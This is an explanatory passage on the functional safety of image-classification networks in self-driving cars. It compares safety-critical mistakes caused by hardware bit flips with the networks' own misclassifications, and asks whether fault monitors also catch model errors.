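ISO/IEC is preparing a three-part successor, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the existing functional-safety standards. The scope of Part 1 does not mention hardware faults. Part 2, proposed under the title *Artificial intelligence*, offers guidance. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application, and the comment period for its committee draft ended on 11 April 2026.

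### Mistakes with and without a fault

Image networks misclassify many pictures even on working hardware, so one might ask whether rare bit flips deserve much attention. *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) compares how dangerous these ordinary mistakes are with how dangerous the mistakes caused by bit flips are.

The researchers first extended the fault injector TensorFI, which could follow an error only through networks whose layers form a single chain. Their version, TensorFI+, identifies how the layers connect and recomputes the affected branches up to the point where they rejoin. They used it on 12 networks for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 13 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They ran each network on 10,000 images without faults, then injected 3,000 random faults, using both images the network had classified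 correctly and images it had misclassified. Each fault flipped one bit in the output of one layer.

To judge the danger, they sorted the classes by how a self-driving car should react to them. The safety-relevant groups include people, large animals, two-wheelers, four-wheelers and large structures, but not household objects or small animals. A mistake is safety-critical if it moves a safety-relevant object into a different group, such as mistaking a boy for a flower. Mistaking a boy for a girl is not critical because both are people, and mistaking a flower for a boy is not critical because it only makes the car too cautious.

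| Safety-critical share | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Of the network's own mistakes | under 10% | about 20% |
| Of the changes of class caused by bit flips | 26% | about 37% |
| Ratio reported in the paper | 4.1 | 2.3 |

When a network makes a mistake without a hardware fault, the class it picks tends to be similar to the correct one. One network misclassified babies as girls or boys and buses as streetcars. Bit flips made the same network classify a tank as a keyboard or a clock, and made another classify a police van as a tench, a kind of fish. Laskar and colleagues conclude that safety-critical systems probably need protection from hardware faults even though the networks in them are less than 100% accurate.

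The 26% is close to what a random choice of class would produce. About 30% of the sampled ImageNet pictures showed safety-relevant objects. If a fault replaced the class with a random one, nearly every mistake on those pictures would be critical and no mistake on the other pictures would be, so just under 30% of all mistakes would be critical. A harmful flip therefore seems to destroy most of the information the network had computed about the object.

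The two shares also use different reference points. The study compares the prediction with the true class when counting the network's own mistakes, but with the fault-free prediction when counting the effects of bit flips, even if that prediction was already wrong. In one example, a network took a scuba diver for a snorkel, and ten faults then changed "snorkel" to other classes, including "broccoli" and, in one case, the correct class. None of the ten counted as critical, because a snorkel is not safety-relevant.

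### How often each kind of mistake occurs

The higher critical share applies only after a fault has changed the class. In the ImageNet networks, an average of 1.9% of bit flips on correctly classified images changed the class. If 26% of those changes are critical, a random flip causes a safety-critical mistake about 0.5% of the time. Without faults, the same networks misclassify about 25% of images. The reported ratio of 4.1 implies that about 6% of these mistakes are critical, or 1.6% of all images. Even if a bit flipped during every inference, the network's own inaccuracy would cause about three times as many safety-critical mistakes as the flips.

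Nearly all inferences run without a hardware fault. At 10 frames per second, a network that gets 1% of frames wrong misjudges 360 of the 36,000 frames it processes each hour. A hardware failure rate of 10 FIT means one failure in 100 million hours, and in that time the network would misjudge 36 billion frames on healthy hardware.

Most of those wrong frames do no harm, because driving software usually tracks objects over several frames and can filter out a single error. If the car reacted wrongly only after five wrong frames in a row, and the errors were independent, this would happen about once in 280,000 hours, which is still 360 times the rate of 10 FIT. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a network that gets one wrong is likely to get the next wrong, and the true rate could be much higher.

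Tracking also filters out a transient fault that spoils one frame, but it cannot compensate for a permanent fault that spoils every frame. Such a fault could cause 36,000 wrong frames in an hour. That is tiny beside 36 billion, but a car that misjudges every frame for an hour is in far more danger than thousands of cars with a few scattered errors each. Hardware protection can therefore be worthwhile even though hardware faults cause very few of the wrong frames. A monitor with 99% coverage of a 10 FIT failure rate reduces the undetected rate to 0.1 FIT, but it does not reduce the 360 wrong frames an hour unless it can also detect model errors.

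### Whether a monitor for bit flips detects model errors

Monitors that check the computation itself cannot detect model errors, however well they detect bit flips. If a network misclassifies a scene on healthy hardware, a second run gives the same wrong class, the checksums match and the memory's error-correcting codes detect no errors. The monitors' recall on model errors is therefore zero, apart from chance false alarms.

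Monitors that examine activations have a better chance of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because such inputs may produce unusual activations. The quantile monitor that Geissler and colleagues tested in 2023 detected both memory faults and images spoiled by noise, blur or low contrast. This is some evidence that detection of hardware faults carries over to corrupted inputs, at least for monitors that examine the whole distribution of activations. They also point out that detectors based on the maximum activation range miss the subtler errors that input corruption can cause, so a range check's good results on bit flips would be weaker evidence that it detects corrupted inputs.

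However, the monitor's decision tree was trained on the same types of corruption that appeared in the test. Its success therefore doesn't show that it would detect an overturned lorry or any other disturbance missing from its training. The campaign also counted only mistakes that a disturbance had caused. AlexNet classified 60% of the undisturbed images correctly, and the campaign counted the other 40% as fault-free too. Training on such data doesn't teach a monitor to raise an alarm when the network misclassifies an undisturbed image.

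A network may also give a wrong answer while every activation looks normal. TR 5469 notes that classifiers often fail silently, with incorrect but confident outputs. A network that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky may produce much the same activations as it does for real sky, and those activations were common when the team recorded the monitor's reference values. A bit flip, by contrast, usually makes activations depart from the network's normal behaviour.

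One alternative in TR 5469 is to train several models independently, so that they are unlikely to fail on the same cases. Comparing the outputs of two such models could reveal hardware faults and some model errors, but the models would also disagree on many pictures when the hardware is working.

A team can measure the transfer directly by running the monitor on undisturbed, labelled images and comparing its alarm rates for right and wrong answers. At 60% accuracy, AlexNet would get about 400 of 1,000 images wrong. If the monitor flagged 20 of those 400 answers and 30 of the 600 right ones, its alarm rate would be 5% in both groups, and an alarm would be no help in identifying wrong answers. If it flagged 200 of the 400 and still 30 of the 600, it would detect half of the model errors, and the team could claim that recall separately from the hardware coverage.
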